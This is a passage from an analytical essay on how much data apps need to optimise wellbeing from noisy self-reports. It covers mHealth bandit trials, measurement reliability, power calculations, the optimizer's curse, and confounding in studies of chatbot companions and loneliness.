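The study had two phases of two weeks. For the first, the researchers assigned parents at random: 7 only rated their stress, and 21 received exercises that the chatbot picked at random. (One parent completed neither phase.) In the second phase, 10 parents received random exercises and 16 received PCAR's choices. Ben Yehuda and colleagues write that they divided the participants into these two groups, but not that they did so at random. The average falls in stress, in points on the 7-point scale, were:

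| Participants | First phase | Second phase, random exercises | Second phase, PCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 who began without exercises | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 21 who began with random exercises | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The top row, where PCAR looks best, is based on seven people. Their stress fell by 0.64 points with PCAR and 0.39 with random exercises, and rose slightly with no exercises. They were split into two groups for the second phase, so at least one group had three members or fewer. The researchers plot 95% confidence intervals as error bars but don't give the numbers. Among the other 21 parents, PCAR's advantage over random exercises was only 0.15 points.

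The best-supported finding is that doing an exercise lowered reported stress more than just rating it did. In the randomised first phase, the estimated difference was 0.32 points (p = 0.001) in a model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person. Even this comparison could be biased, because the chatbot only collected ratings when parents agreed to take part. They agreed 77% of the time when asked only to rate their stress, and 49% of the time when offered an exercise. If parents offered an exercise mostly agreed when they had a quiet few minutes ahead, their stress might have fallen anyway.

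The evidence that PCAR chose better exercises is much weaker. Its results in the second phase did not differ significantly from those of random exercises in the first. Ben Yehuda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PCAR performed better, partly because its effect lasted through the two weeks while that of random exercises declined. With so few people, a couple of unusually calm or stressful weeks could produce this pattern. The effects of random exercises also did not differ significantly between the first and second phases, so it isn't clear that PCAR had much fatigue to prevent. Parents accepted 44% of PCAR's prompts, slightly fewer than the 49% for random exercises, although PCAR's rate did not fall during the phase.

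The researchers also used a longer questionnaire, the Perceived Stress Scale, at the beginning, middle and end. The average score dropped from 18.3 to 16.0 over the four weeks. Every group received exercises for at least half of that time, so there was no untreated group to show how much scores would have dropped without the exercises.

### Why one team decided not to ask

Gonzalez and colleagues considered using self-reports as the reward in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the app can send a notification to encourage low-salt choices. The researchers could have asked participants on the spot what they chose, but decided against it because the questions would be a burden, many answers would be missing, and the answers might not match what people actually did.

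The stress study confirms the worry about missing answers. The chatbot started 1,207 conversations but got both ratings in only 566, or 47%. The gaps also followed a pattern. At 1 p.m. in the first phase, parents accepted only about 26% of the exercises offered, compared with 86% of the requests simply to rate their stress. An algorithm that learns from such data will get little information about lunchtimes, and that information will come from the parents who were least busy.

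No laboratory test can show that someone who reports feeling cheerful is wrong, whereas tests can check how much salt people eat, even if too slowly to guide an app from one meal to the next. A mood app therefore has less to gain from replacing self-reports, because any replacement would have to be validated against them.

Gonzalez and colleagues instead rewarded the algorithm when a participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving. The phone can record this without asking the participant anything, and participants might use the app to look up low-salt options. The team treats app use as a proxy and notes that it is likely to fail once participants learn to choose low-salt food without help, as some may have done by the last month of the study. Those participants no longer open the app, so the algorithm receives no reward and sends them fewer notifications, even though the intervention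 has worked. The team accepted this because too many notifications would be a burden anyway. In a mood app, the same reward would count a user who feels well and doesn't open the app as a failure.

The team also expected each participant to use the app only enough to reach two to four decision points a week, so the first update, after two months, would draw on about 17 to 35 yes-or-no outcomes per person. More frequent updates would have taken more computing time without adding much information. The trial was still under way when Gonzalez and colleagues described its design, and they reported no results on whether the algorithm reduced salt intake.

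### Rationing messages in HeartSteps

HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to be more active. Researchers have run four micro-randomised trials of it since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). In the first, which lasted 42 days, activity suggestions increased people's step counts over the next half hour. Suggestions to walk had a larger effect than suggestions to interrupt sitting with a brief movement, according to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024).

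A later version of HeartSteps used Thompson sampling to decide when to send a suggestion. Its reward was the logarithm of the step count, so an increase from 100 to 200 steps counted as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists people's feelings about physical activity as another possible reward. Using these feelings would bring the app closer to optimising wellbeing but would also bring back the problem of missing answers.

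Even with step counts, it is hard to tell whether a bandit has learned anything about an individual. Two identical users would soon get different suggestions if one happened to take more steps after the first few messages. The suggestions would seem personalised, but the difference would be due to chance. *Did we personalize?* (2023) proposes using resampling to check for this, and uses HeartSteps, which had 91 users, as its case study. The same check would be useful for PCAR, which had even fewer users.

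*Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) covers a different part of the app, an algorithm that rations messages asking people to stand up or move around. The algorithm was designed to send an average of 1.5 messages a day, spread evenly over the times when people were sitting, and did not learn which messages worked.

Every five minutes, the app checks whether the participant has taken fewer than 150 steps in the last 40 minutes. If so, and if the participant is available, it sends a message with the probability

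p = (budget − probabilities already used) / (1 + expected number of further sedentary checks)

The budget covers a four-hour block. If the budget is 0.5 messages and the forecast is 19 more sedentary checks after the current one, the probability is 0.5/20 = 0.025. After ten such checks, the app has used half the budget. If the forecast is then only four more checks after the current one, the app raises the probability to 0.25/5 = 0.05.

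The 82 participants received an average of 1.49 messages a day (95% confidence interval 1.365 to 1.615). The most active group received 1.1 a day, while less active people who sat for at least eight hours received 2.0. The app applied the same rules to everyone, so it sent more messages to people who gave it more opportunities to do so.

The trial also had technical problems that would not have appeared in a simulation. A time-zone error made the app use its minimum probability of 0.005 at some decision points, mostly in the last block of the day. For nearly eight weeks, a server fault stopped step counts from reaching the researchers.

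These results apply only partly to a mood app. They show that developers can control the number of messages in real life, at least on average. They also suggest that developers should check how many suggestions each person gets and when. If the time-zone error had occurred in a mood app, the algorithm would have learned very little about evening suggestions, and the cause would not have been obvious from its estimates. But Meng and colleagues did not evaluate whether the learning algorithm made anybody more active, and HeartSteps did not use mood as a reward.

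### When a suggestion wears off

Limiting the number of messages reduces the burden on users, but a suggestion can also lose its effect because they have seen it too often. Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025), in *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, present a bandit that allows for this. (This is a different Li from the one who led the MindPilot study.) Their model gives each option a state x, which we can think of as its freshness. After each decision, the freshness changes according to

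xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·πₜ + K

Here πₜ is 1 if the algorithm chose the option at time t and 0 if it did not. A determines how much of the current freshness carries over, B is the effect of using the option (negative if people get tired of it), and K allows freshness to recover. The expected reward is

E[rₜ] = C·xₜ + D·θ

where θ is the part of the option's effect that does not wear off, and C and D set the weight of each part.

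Suppose the reward is the number of points a suggestion adds to the user's mood rating. For walks, let A = 0.8, B = −0.2 and K = 0.2, so freshness approaches 1 with rest and 0 with daily use. With C = 0.4, D = 1 and θ = 0.1, a completely fresh walk adds 0.50 points. If the app suggests walks every day, the second adds 0.42, the third 0.36 and the fourth 0.30. If it skips three days after the third walk, the next one adds 0.40.

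Now suppose a phone call always adds 0.35 points. After three days of walks, a bandit that compares averages will probably keep suggesting walks, because they have added 0.43 points on average. But the next walk will add only 0.30. An algorithm given the equations could switch to phone calls on the fourth day and return to walks on the sixth, when a walk would again add more than a call.

Li, Mintz and colleagues' algorithm, ROGUE-TS, applies Thompson sampling to this model. It draws plausible values of both θ and x for each option and chooses the option with the highest predicted reward. It then uses the actual reward to update its estimates for that option and advances every option's freshness by one step. However, it requires the values of A, B and K in advance. A developer would have to estimate them from earlier data, which a new mood app doesn't have.

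The researchers prove a limit on the algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an algorithm that knows all the true values. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic term, regret after T decisions grows no faster than T^(3/4). The limit on the average loss per decision therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many decisions. At one decision a day, the limit reached after 90 days would not halve until day 1,440, almost four years after the start. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

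To test ROGUE-TS, the researchers simulated office workers using data from a trial of messages that prompted people to stand or move. The reward was the reduction in sitting time from the half hour before each decision to the half hour after it. Over 1,000 decisions, ROGUE-TS produced nearly one more minute of standing per half hour than the next best algorithm. The next best algorithm was probably the best of those that do not model habituation, because the researchers describe ROGUE-TS's rewards as close to those of ROGUE-UCB, an older algorithm that does. If so, modelling habituation made more difference than using Thompson sampling. The researchers also report that ROGUE-TS had lower regret than existing methods in a test based on data from a bipolar disorder trial.

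The simulated workers got tired of messages and recovered according to the same kind of equation that ROGUE-TS uses. The simulation therefore shows that the algorithm works if people behave as the model assumes, but real people may not. Someone might get tired of walks for good, or come to enjoy them more with practice.

Personalisation can also leave researchers with too little data on the options that the algorithm rarely chooses. Li, Mintz and colleagues deal with this by giving every option a minimum probability of being chosen. In their simulations, the algorithms without a minimum earned more reward but could not reliably detect which messages worked. Adding the minimum made detection reliable but moderately increased regret.

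### Ranking a feed by what people value

Social media platforms have far more data than a health app, but they mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. A platform could also rank posts by predicted satisfaction, by asking a small share of its users whether a post had been worth their time and training a surrogate model to predict the answer for other users and posts.

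Suppose the model gives one post a 30% chance of a click and a 40% chance that the user will call it worthwhile, and gives another post 20% and 70%. Ranking by clicks puts the first post on top. Adding the two predictions with equal weight puts the second on top, with a score of 0.9 against 0.7. This method needs few answers from each person, because everyone's answers help to train the same model. But it optimises satisfaction with single posts, and someone can find each post worthwhile and still regret spending the whole evening on them.

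In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured whether other kinds of ranking affected wellbeing. They used a browser extension to alter people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or news from credible sources. Four alternatives aimed to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the fifth to improve knowledge of the news.

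Taken together, the five rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, but also lowered an index of people's recent experiences on the platforms by 0.038. Adding news lowered both indices the most, hostility by 0.044 and experience by 0.068. A platform that used the experience index as its reward would therefore have rejected the ranking that reduced hostility most. Time spent would have been no clearer a guide, since it rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit.

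The null result for wellbeing does not rule out that a ranking based on satisfaction could help, because none of the five rankings targeted wellbeing or satisfaction. The extension also worked only on desktop computers. Most people use social media mainly on their phones, so many participants probably saw a lot of posts in the usual order. Stray and colleagues cite an experience sampling study that linked Twitter use to lower wellbeing in the short term, but this association doesn't show that a different ranking would have made people feel better.

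The experiment detected only very small effects. A change of 0.038 standard deviations would be less than 0.1 points on the mood app's scale. Stray and colleagues could detect a change that small because they had thousands of participants, while the app collects one rating a day from one user.

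## How much data does a noisy wellbeing signal require?

The app would need about 3,100 ratings to detect that one suggestion raises a user's mood by 0.2 points more than another. Collecting them would take more than eight years at one rating every evening. A better questionnaire would help only a little, because most of the noise comes from real ups and downs in the user's life.

### How reliable are the scores?

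Alan Krueger and David Schkade estimated the reliability of wellbeing questions by asking people the same questions on two occasions and correlating the answers. This correlation equals the reliability if people's true wellbeing doesn't change between the two occasions and the errors are unrelated. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* (Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports that they and earlier researchers found a reliability of about 0.60 for a single life satisfaction question.

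Kapteyn and colleagues applied the same method to 3,938 members of an American internet panel, who answered twice, 27 days apart on average. Smaller groups of 415 to 477 people answered the questions in the last three rows.

| Measure | Correlation between the two occasions |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale (five statements) | 0.79 |
| Single questions about present life satisfaction | 0.67 to 0.74 |
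| "How happy did you feel yesterday?" | 0.57 |
| Single feelings yesterday, five-point answers | 0.42 to 0.59 |
| Single feelings yesterday, seven-point answers | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Single feelings yesterday, yes or no | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Kapteyn and colleagues conclude that finer answer scales are more reliable. Yes-or-no answers were the least reliable, but five-point scales were mostly more reliable than seven-point scales, and the seven-point questions took twice as long to answer (about 17 seconds each).

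The five-statement scale is more reliable than a single statement because some of the errors cancel. On their own, its statements had correlations of 0.65 to 0.73, with an average of 0.69. If their errors were all independent, the average of five statements would have a reliability of about

5 × 0.69 / (1 + 4 × 0.69) = 0.92

The actual figure was only 0.79, so much of what changed between the two occasions must have affected all five answers together. This could be a passing bad mood or a real change in people's lives. Either way, adding a sixth statement would not average it out.

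Over a shorter interval, real change is less likely to explain why people's answers differ. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study that asked people about their life satisfaction at the start and end of an hour-long interview. The two answers correlated at only 0.62. Long-running surveys give somewhat higher estimates of reliability, from 0.67 to 0.75. The higher figure comes from a method that allows for someone really being more satisfied than usual in a particular year, which simpler methods count as error. *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012) reports that this method raised the estimates by an average of 16% across four national surveys with over 68,000 participants.

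Separating error from real change is even harder for daily mood. Someone who reports being happy one Tuesday and sad on another four weeks later may have answered accurately both times. To separate them, Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling*, repeated a question within the same short survey. Feelings are unlikely to change in a few seconds, so any difference between the two answers is probably error. In one of their studies, 91 people rated twelve emotions from 0 to 100 up to ten times a day for a week, according to *How do you assess the reliability of single-item ratings in ESM/EMA?*, a post from m-Path, the survey software that the team develops.

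A developer could easily copy this method by having the app occasionally ask the mood question twice. To estimate the typical error in a single answer, the developer would square the difference between each pair of answers, average the squares, divide by two (because both answers contain error) and take the square root. If four pairs of ratings differed by 1, 0, 2 and 1 points, the average square would be 1.5 and the typical error √0.75, or about 0.9 points.

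Dejonckheere and colleagues found a typical error of almost a tenth of the scale, which made up about 27% of the total variation in people's ratings. The app's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and therefore a variance of 4. If 27% of that is error, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.04 points, which also happens to be about a tenth of the scale. The other 73% is real variation in mood. (m-Path's post describes the 27% as a share of the variation within each person. If it instead includes lasting differences between people, error makes up a larger share of a single user's ratings.)

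Most of the real variation in wellbeing is also noise to an optimiser. If the user has a bad evening because of an argument at work, a rating of 3 is accurate but gives the app almost no information about the effect of the morning's suggestion. Eliminating measurement error entirely would therefore reduce the number of ratings the app needs by only 27%.

A score can be much better at distinguishing between people than at tracking changes within one person. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, the reliability of differences between people was 0.99, because each person's average drew on many answers. For changes within a person, it was 0.48 for positive feelings and 0.59 for negative ones. An app that personalises its suggestions depends on within-person reliability. Developers can't always look this up because, according to *Evaluation of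 Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, researchers who use experience sampling seldom report reliability.

### Comparing two suggestions

Suppose the app compares walks with phone calls by collecting n ratings after each. The average for each option has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The difference between the two averages has twice that variance, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(2σ²/n).

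By the usual 5% standard, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the app would detect it only half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

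n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of σ = 2 and an effect of δ = 0.2, n is 1,568 ratings per option, or 3,136 in total. One user giving five ratings a day would need about 627 days to provide them. Halving the effect quadruples the number of ratings needed, because n is proportional to 1/δ².

The table uses some of the effects from earlier sections as examples of the size an app might look for. It converts them roughly to the app's scale and assumes the app's usual noise for all of them.

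| Comparison | Difference in points out of 10 | Ratings per option | Days at five ratings a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures selected for fear or at random | 1.7 | 22 | 9 |
| Stress exercise or only rating stress | 0.5 | 251 | 100 |
| Exercise chosen by PCAR or at random | 0.25 | 1,004 | 401 |
| Running example | 0.2 | 1,568 | 627 |
| Social media feed reranked or normal | 0.08 | 9,800 | 3,920 |

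This helps explain why a search with 80 pictures could find frightening animals while the stress study couldn't show that its algorithm beat random choice. Doing an exercise had a fairly large effect, but an optimiser depends on the difference in effect between one exercise and another, which is smaller. The last row uses people's reported experiences on the platforms, because the experiment found no effect on wellbeing.

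The formula assumes that every rating provides independent information. Five ratings from the same day usually don't, because a bad night's sleep can lower all of them. If the app makes one suggestion a day and ratings from the same day have a correlation of ρ beyond any effect of the suggestion, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the app needs about 3,450 ratings per option, which take 1,380 days to collect. If ρ were 1, five ratings would give no more information than one.

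Correlation can also help if the app tries both suggestions equally often within each day, because a bad night would then lower the ratings for both and most of its effect would cancel. The same ρ of 0.3 would reduce the requirement to about 1,100 ratings per option. This works only if the effect of one suggestion has worn off before the app tries the next, but a morning walk might still improve the evening.

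The app needs far more ratings if it suggests only walks to some users and only phone calls to others. In the student study, lasting differences between people accounted for just over half of the variation in both positive and negative feelings. Suppose the same is roughly true of the app's users, so that their usual moods have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as each user's own ratings. (In *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan*, life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2.34 between people on a 0 to 10 scale.) With 30 ratings from each user, the app would need about 1,620 people per option, who would give 48,600 ratings. If it gave every user both suggestions and compared each user's own ratings under the two, it could get the same precision from 1,568 ratings per option.

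People also skip questions. Rohde, Homan and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, prompted 93 Swiss students ten times a day for a week, who completed 54% of the scheduled surveys. At that response rate, the app would have to prompt its user about nine times a day for nearly two years to get five ratings a day.

### Estimating a slope

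Estimating the slope for gradient descent usually takes even more data. As in the first section, suppose the user's rating rises by 0.02 points for each extra minute of walking, or 0.2 points per ten minutes. To measure this slope by finite differences, the app tries a slightly shorter and a slightly longer walk, then divides the difference in average ratings by the difference in length. If one unit is ten minutes and the step is half a unit in each direction, the app compares walks of 15 and 25 minutes.

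The total number of ratings needed for a standard error of s is

N = σ² / (h² × s²)

where h is the step size. With σ = 2, h = 0.5 and s = 0.1, N is 4 / (0.25 × 0.01) = 1,600. The app would then have about a two-in-three chance of estimating the slope at between 0.1 and 0.3. If it had ten inputs to adjust, such as the length of the walk, its timing and the tone of the message, and tested them one at a time, it would need 16,000 ratings. At one rating an evening, that would take 44 years, and the app would have enough information for a single step of gradient descent.

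Larger steps require fewer ratings. With h = 1, the app would compare walks of 10 and 30 minutes and need only 400. But the average slope between 10 and 30 minutes may differ from the slope at 20, especially if the user finds half an hour tiring.

The app could also take many small steps based on poor estimates of the slope, as long as the errors average out. A slope from a single pair of ratings, one after a 15-minute walk and one after a 25-minute walk, would point in the right direction only about 53% of the time, compared with 98% for a slope from 1,600 ratings. The walk length would go up and down, with a slight tendency to move towards the length the user prefers. The app would still need a lot of ratings, but they would be spread over many steps.

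### Making do with fewer ratings

A surrogate model can reduce the number of ratings needed to estimate ten slopes from 16,000 to 1,600. Every day, the app randomly sets each of the ten inputs to its lower or higher value. Each input is then high on about half the days and low on the other half, so the same 1,600 ratings can provide all ten slopes. The simplest surrogate adds up the effects of the ten inputs. This goes wrong if the effects depend on one another, for example if a cheerful tone works in the afternoon but is irritating at 7 a.m. The model then gives the tone's average effect, which might be close to zero. More flexible models can represent such combinations but need more data, or stronger assumptions about which inputs have similar effects.

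Pooling data from many users reduces the time needed to collect enough ratings, but not the number of ratings needed. A hundred users who rate their mood once an evening would provide 3,136 ratings in about a month. If each of them receives both suggestions in random order, lasting differences between users cancel out. However, the pooled average is the right guide for each user only if the suggestion works about equally well for everyone. Suppose walks add 0.6 points for half the users and subtract 0.2 for the other half. The average effect is 0.2 points, so an app that relied on it would recommend walks to everyone, including the half who would be better off without them. Many algorithms compromise by starting with the pooled estimate and moving towards each user's own average as that user's ratings come in.

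The app can reduce the number of ratings it needs by subtracting a baseline, which predicts what each rating would have been without the suggestion. If a rating taken each morning before the suggestion correlates at 0.5 with the evening rating, it predicts 0.5² = 25% of the variation, so the app needs 1,176 ratings per option instead of 1,568. Adding sleep, weather and the day of the week to the baseline might reduce the number further. No baseline can predict random error in the rating itself, so if that error accounts for 27% of the variation, the app still needs at least 423 ratings per option. The baseline must use only data from before the suggestion, because adjusting for mood at noon, for example, would subtract part of the benefit of a morning walk.

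Researchers have also developed formulas to calculate how many participants a micro-randomised trial needs. Until recently, these covered trials with only two options, such as a message and no message. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, extend them to several options with a yes-or-no outcome. They mention a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use that randomised people among no message and six types of message. The effect of an option is the logarithm of a ratio:

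effect = log (chance of a yes with the option / chance of a yes with no message)

If users call 40% of their days good without a suggestion, 45% with a phone call and 50% with a walk, the effects on the log scale are 0.12 for the call and 0.22 for the walk. A developer can use Lin and Qian's formula to calculate how many participants a trial needs to detect the difference between the two, or to test whether any of the suggestions has an effect. Their simulations show that violating some of the formula's assumptions has little effect on the trial's power, while violating others changes it.

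The effects also depend on how often the trial uses each option. Lin and Qian define an effect as the result of departing from the trial's schedule at one decision point, averaged over the messages people had already received. A trial that suggests walks twice a week can therefore find a clear benefit without showing that daily suggestions would help.

Developers should probably avoid a yes-or-no outcome when they have the choice. If the app recorded only whether each rating was above or below the user's average, a 0.2-point improvement would raise the share of above-average ratings from 50% to about 54%. Detecting this would take around 2,460 ratings per option, over 50% more than with the full scale.

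The calculations so far divide the ratings equally between options, but a bandit is designed to favour whichever option seems better. If the app suggests walks with probability p and phone calls otherwise, the total number of ratings needed to detect a 0.2-point difference is 784 / (p × (1 − p)). That gives 3,136 ratings for an even split, 4,900 if the app suggests one option only 20% of the time, and 8,711 if it does so only 10% of the time.

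Li, Mintz and colleagues give every option a minimum probability, which keeps this total from growing too large. In their analysis, the trade-off with reward improves with more participants, presumably because each person then has to try fewer of the suggestions that seem worse.

### When noise picks the winner

Random error slows learning but doesn't change which option is best. If walks add 0.3 points and phone calls add 0.1, the averages will approach those values however noisy the individual ratings are, provided the app keeps trying both and the errors average to zero. Noise becomes misleading when the app selects the option with the highest score and then treats that score as accurate.

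Suppose the app tests 20 suggestions, none of which has any effect, and collects 100 ratings for each. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, each average has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning suggestion will appear to raise the user's mood by about 1.87 × 0.2 = 0.37 points. Each estimate is unbiased before the app picks a winner, but the highest is probably one that chance has raised.

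James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They showed that when a decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The score exaggerates the improvement, but if the estimates are equally noisy, the winner is still, on average, at least as good as a suggestion chosen at random. In other forms, optimising harder can do harm.

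To work out how much of an apparent gain is real, we need to know how much the suggestions really differ. Let the true effects t have an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and let each estimate be

m = t + e

where e is random error with standard deviation s. If both are normally distributed, the best prediction of t from m is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of t and m divided by the variance of m. Since e is independent of t, the covariance is just τ², while the variance of m is τ² + s². The expected true effect is therefore

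E[t | m] = m × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction is the reliability of the estimates. Multiplying by it is called shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

If the 20 suggestions have true effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The winner appears to gain 1.87 × 0.22 = 0.42 points. The reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the true gain is only about 0.08 points. More ratings narrow the gap from both sides:

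| Ratings per suggestion | Reliability | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The search with 25 ratings per suggestion is the least reliable, but its winner has the highest score. A developer who judged these searches by their winners' scores would therefore prefer it, even though its winner is actually the worst.

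The same thing happens if the developer adds more suggestions without collecting more data. With 2,000 ratings in total, the app could test 20 suggestions 100 times each or 200 suggestions 10 times each. Going from 20 to 200 suggestions raises the winner's apparent gain from 0.42 to 1.76 points but lowers its true gain from 0.08 to 0.04. The larger set probably contains a better suggestion, but ten ratings per suggestion are far too few to find it.

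An evolutionary search that rates each new message only once is an extreme case. Suppose the app writes eight versions of its morning message and keeps the one with the highest single rating. The winner will appear to be about 2.8 points better than average. If the true differences between messages again have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, its true advantage will be less than 0.01 points. The laboratory searches could work with so few ratings because a spider and a rabbit differ far more in how frightening they are than two morning messages differ in their effect on a person's day.

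When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the expected gain but leaves the ranking unchanged. When some options have fewer ratings than others, it can change which option ranks first. Suppose singing appears to add 0.5 points after 25 ratings, and walks appear to add 0.3 after 400. With τ = 0.1, singing has a reliability of 0.06 and an expected true effect of 0.03 points, while walks have a reliability of 0.5 and an expected effect of 0.15. The app should therefore recommend walks, although it might still suggest singing again to learn more about its effect.

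An app would rarely know τ in advance. It can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance due to error from the variance of the observed averages. In the main example, this gives 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01. But with only 20 suggestions, the observed variance typically varies by about 0.016 from one experiment to another, so the estimate of τ² could easily be zero or more than twice the true value. Data on similar suggestions from other users would help.

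The app can also collect new ratings for the winner and a comparison suggestion, and ignore the ratings it used to choose the winner. Earlier luck then no longer inflates the winner's average. But confirming a true gain of 0.08 points with 80% power would take about 9,800 ratings per option, or 19,600 in total, nearly ten times the 2,000 in the original search.

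## What else could have moved the score?

A song that raises people's mood by 0.3 points can appear to lower it by 1.2 if they mostly play it when they feel low. More ratings would make an app's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Suppose the users of a music app decide for themselves when to play the song. They play it in 70% of low moments, when their mood would otherwise average 4 out of 10, and in 20% of good moments, when it would average 7. The song always adds 0.3 points. With 100 moments of each kind, the app's logs contain:

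| Moments | With the song | Without the song |
|---|---|---|
| 100 low | 70 ratings, average 4.3 | 30 ratings, average 4.0 |
| 100 good | 20 ratings, average 7.3 | 80 ratings, average 7.0 |
| All 200 | 90 ratings, average 4.97 | 110 ratings, average 6.18 |

Most of the ratings with the song come from low moments, and most of those without it come from good ones. Low mood affects both the choice of song and the rating that follows, so it confounds the comparison. An algorithm trained on these logs would stop recommending a song that helps.

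### Adjusting the logs

If the app knows how users felt beforehand, it can compare low moments with low moments and good with good, and then average the two differences:

effect = 0.5 × (4.3 − 4.0) + 0.5 × (7.3 − 7.0) = 0.3

This adjustment gives the right answer if the app accurately records everything that affects both the choice of song and the later rating. Wellbeing scores are rarely that accurate. If the app mistakes low mood for good, or good for low, in one moment in five, the song seems to lower mood by 0.70 points in the moments recorded as low and by 0.84 in those recorded as good. After the adjustment, the song still seems to lower mood by about 0.8 points, because adjusting for a noisy measure of mood has removed less than a third of the confounding.

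Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) tried to build this kind of adjustment into reinforcement learning. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* describes their video recommender, which normally maximises engagement. If a user seems stressed or disappointed for three days, it switches to a reinforcement learning algorithm that earns extra reward for improving whatever appears to cause the user's emotions the next day. The researchers looked for these causes using causal discovery, a family of methods that infer from patterns in the data which variables influence which.

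The recommender improved emotional recovery, but only in a simulation of 1,000 users over 30 days. The emotions were also guessed from behaviour. For example, a day with a lot of scrolling and little watching counted as stressed, and a burst of likes and shares counted as excited. So when causal discovery links engagement to emotion, it may partly be recovering the rules used to label the emotions. The results are also hard to interpret because longer watching was identified as a leading cause of both stress and happiness the next day.

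The method also assumes no unobserved confounders, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for real users. In the song example, if the log didn't record earlier mood, causal discovery could wrongly identify the song as a cause of people's sadness.

### Do chatbot companions make people lonely?

Research on AI companions has a similar problem. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a survey that Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covered 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, most strongly when they mainly wanted companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with the chatbots also tended to have lower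 wellbeing.

Chatting may have made these people feel worse. But people who already felt bad may have turned to a chatbot for comfort, just as the app's users turned to the song. Or something else, such as a divorce, may have both lowered their wellbeing and given them more free time to chat. Stanford writes that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support", but a survey that measures use and wellbeing at the same time can't show which came first.

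Following people over time helps, though less than one might expect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two surveys of Character.AI users about a year apart, with 1,182 people in the first and 439 in the second. With initial wellbeing and use at the second survey held constant, heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. It did predict heavier use a year later, which was associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect association of −0.03 standard deviations, or 0.06 points on the mood app's scale.

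The researchers favour the explanation that chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. However, the data on time with others, later chatbot use and later wellbeing all come from the second survey. People who lost touch with friends during the year might have felt worse and started using chatbots more as a result, which would produce the same pattern.

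The apparent direction of cause can also depend on which measure is used. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the study used a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When it used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

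A company that optimises a companion chatbot on its own logs may find that people who have longer conversations are lonelier. The logs would look much the same whether long conversations make people lonelier or lonely people seek them out. In the first case, the algorithm should cut long conversations short, but in the second it may learn to do so even if the conversations help.

### Bad days that pass on their own

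Many apps offer help when a user reports feeling low, which is when the next rating is likely to rise anyway. An unusually low rating often combines a passing event, such as an argument, with random error in the rating. Neither is likely to be as bad next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If two successive ratings have a correlation of r and the same spread, the expected next rating is

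next = average + r × (current − average)

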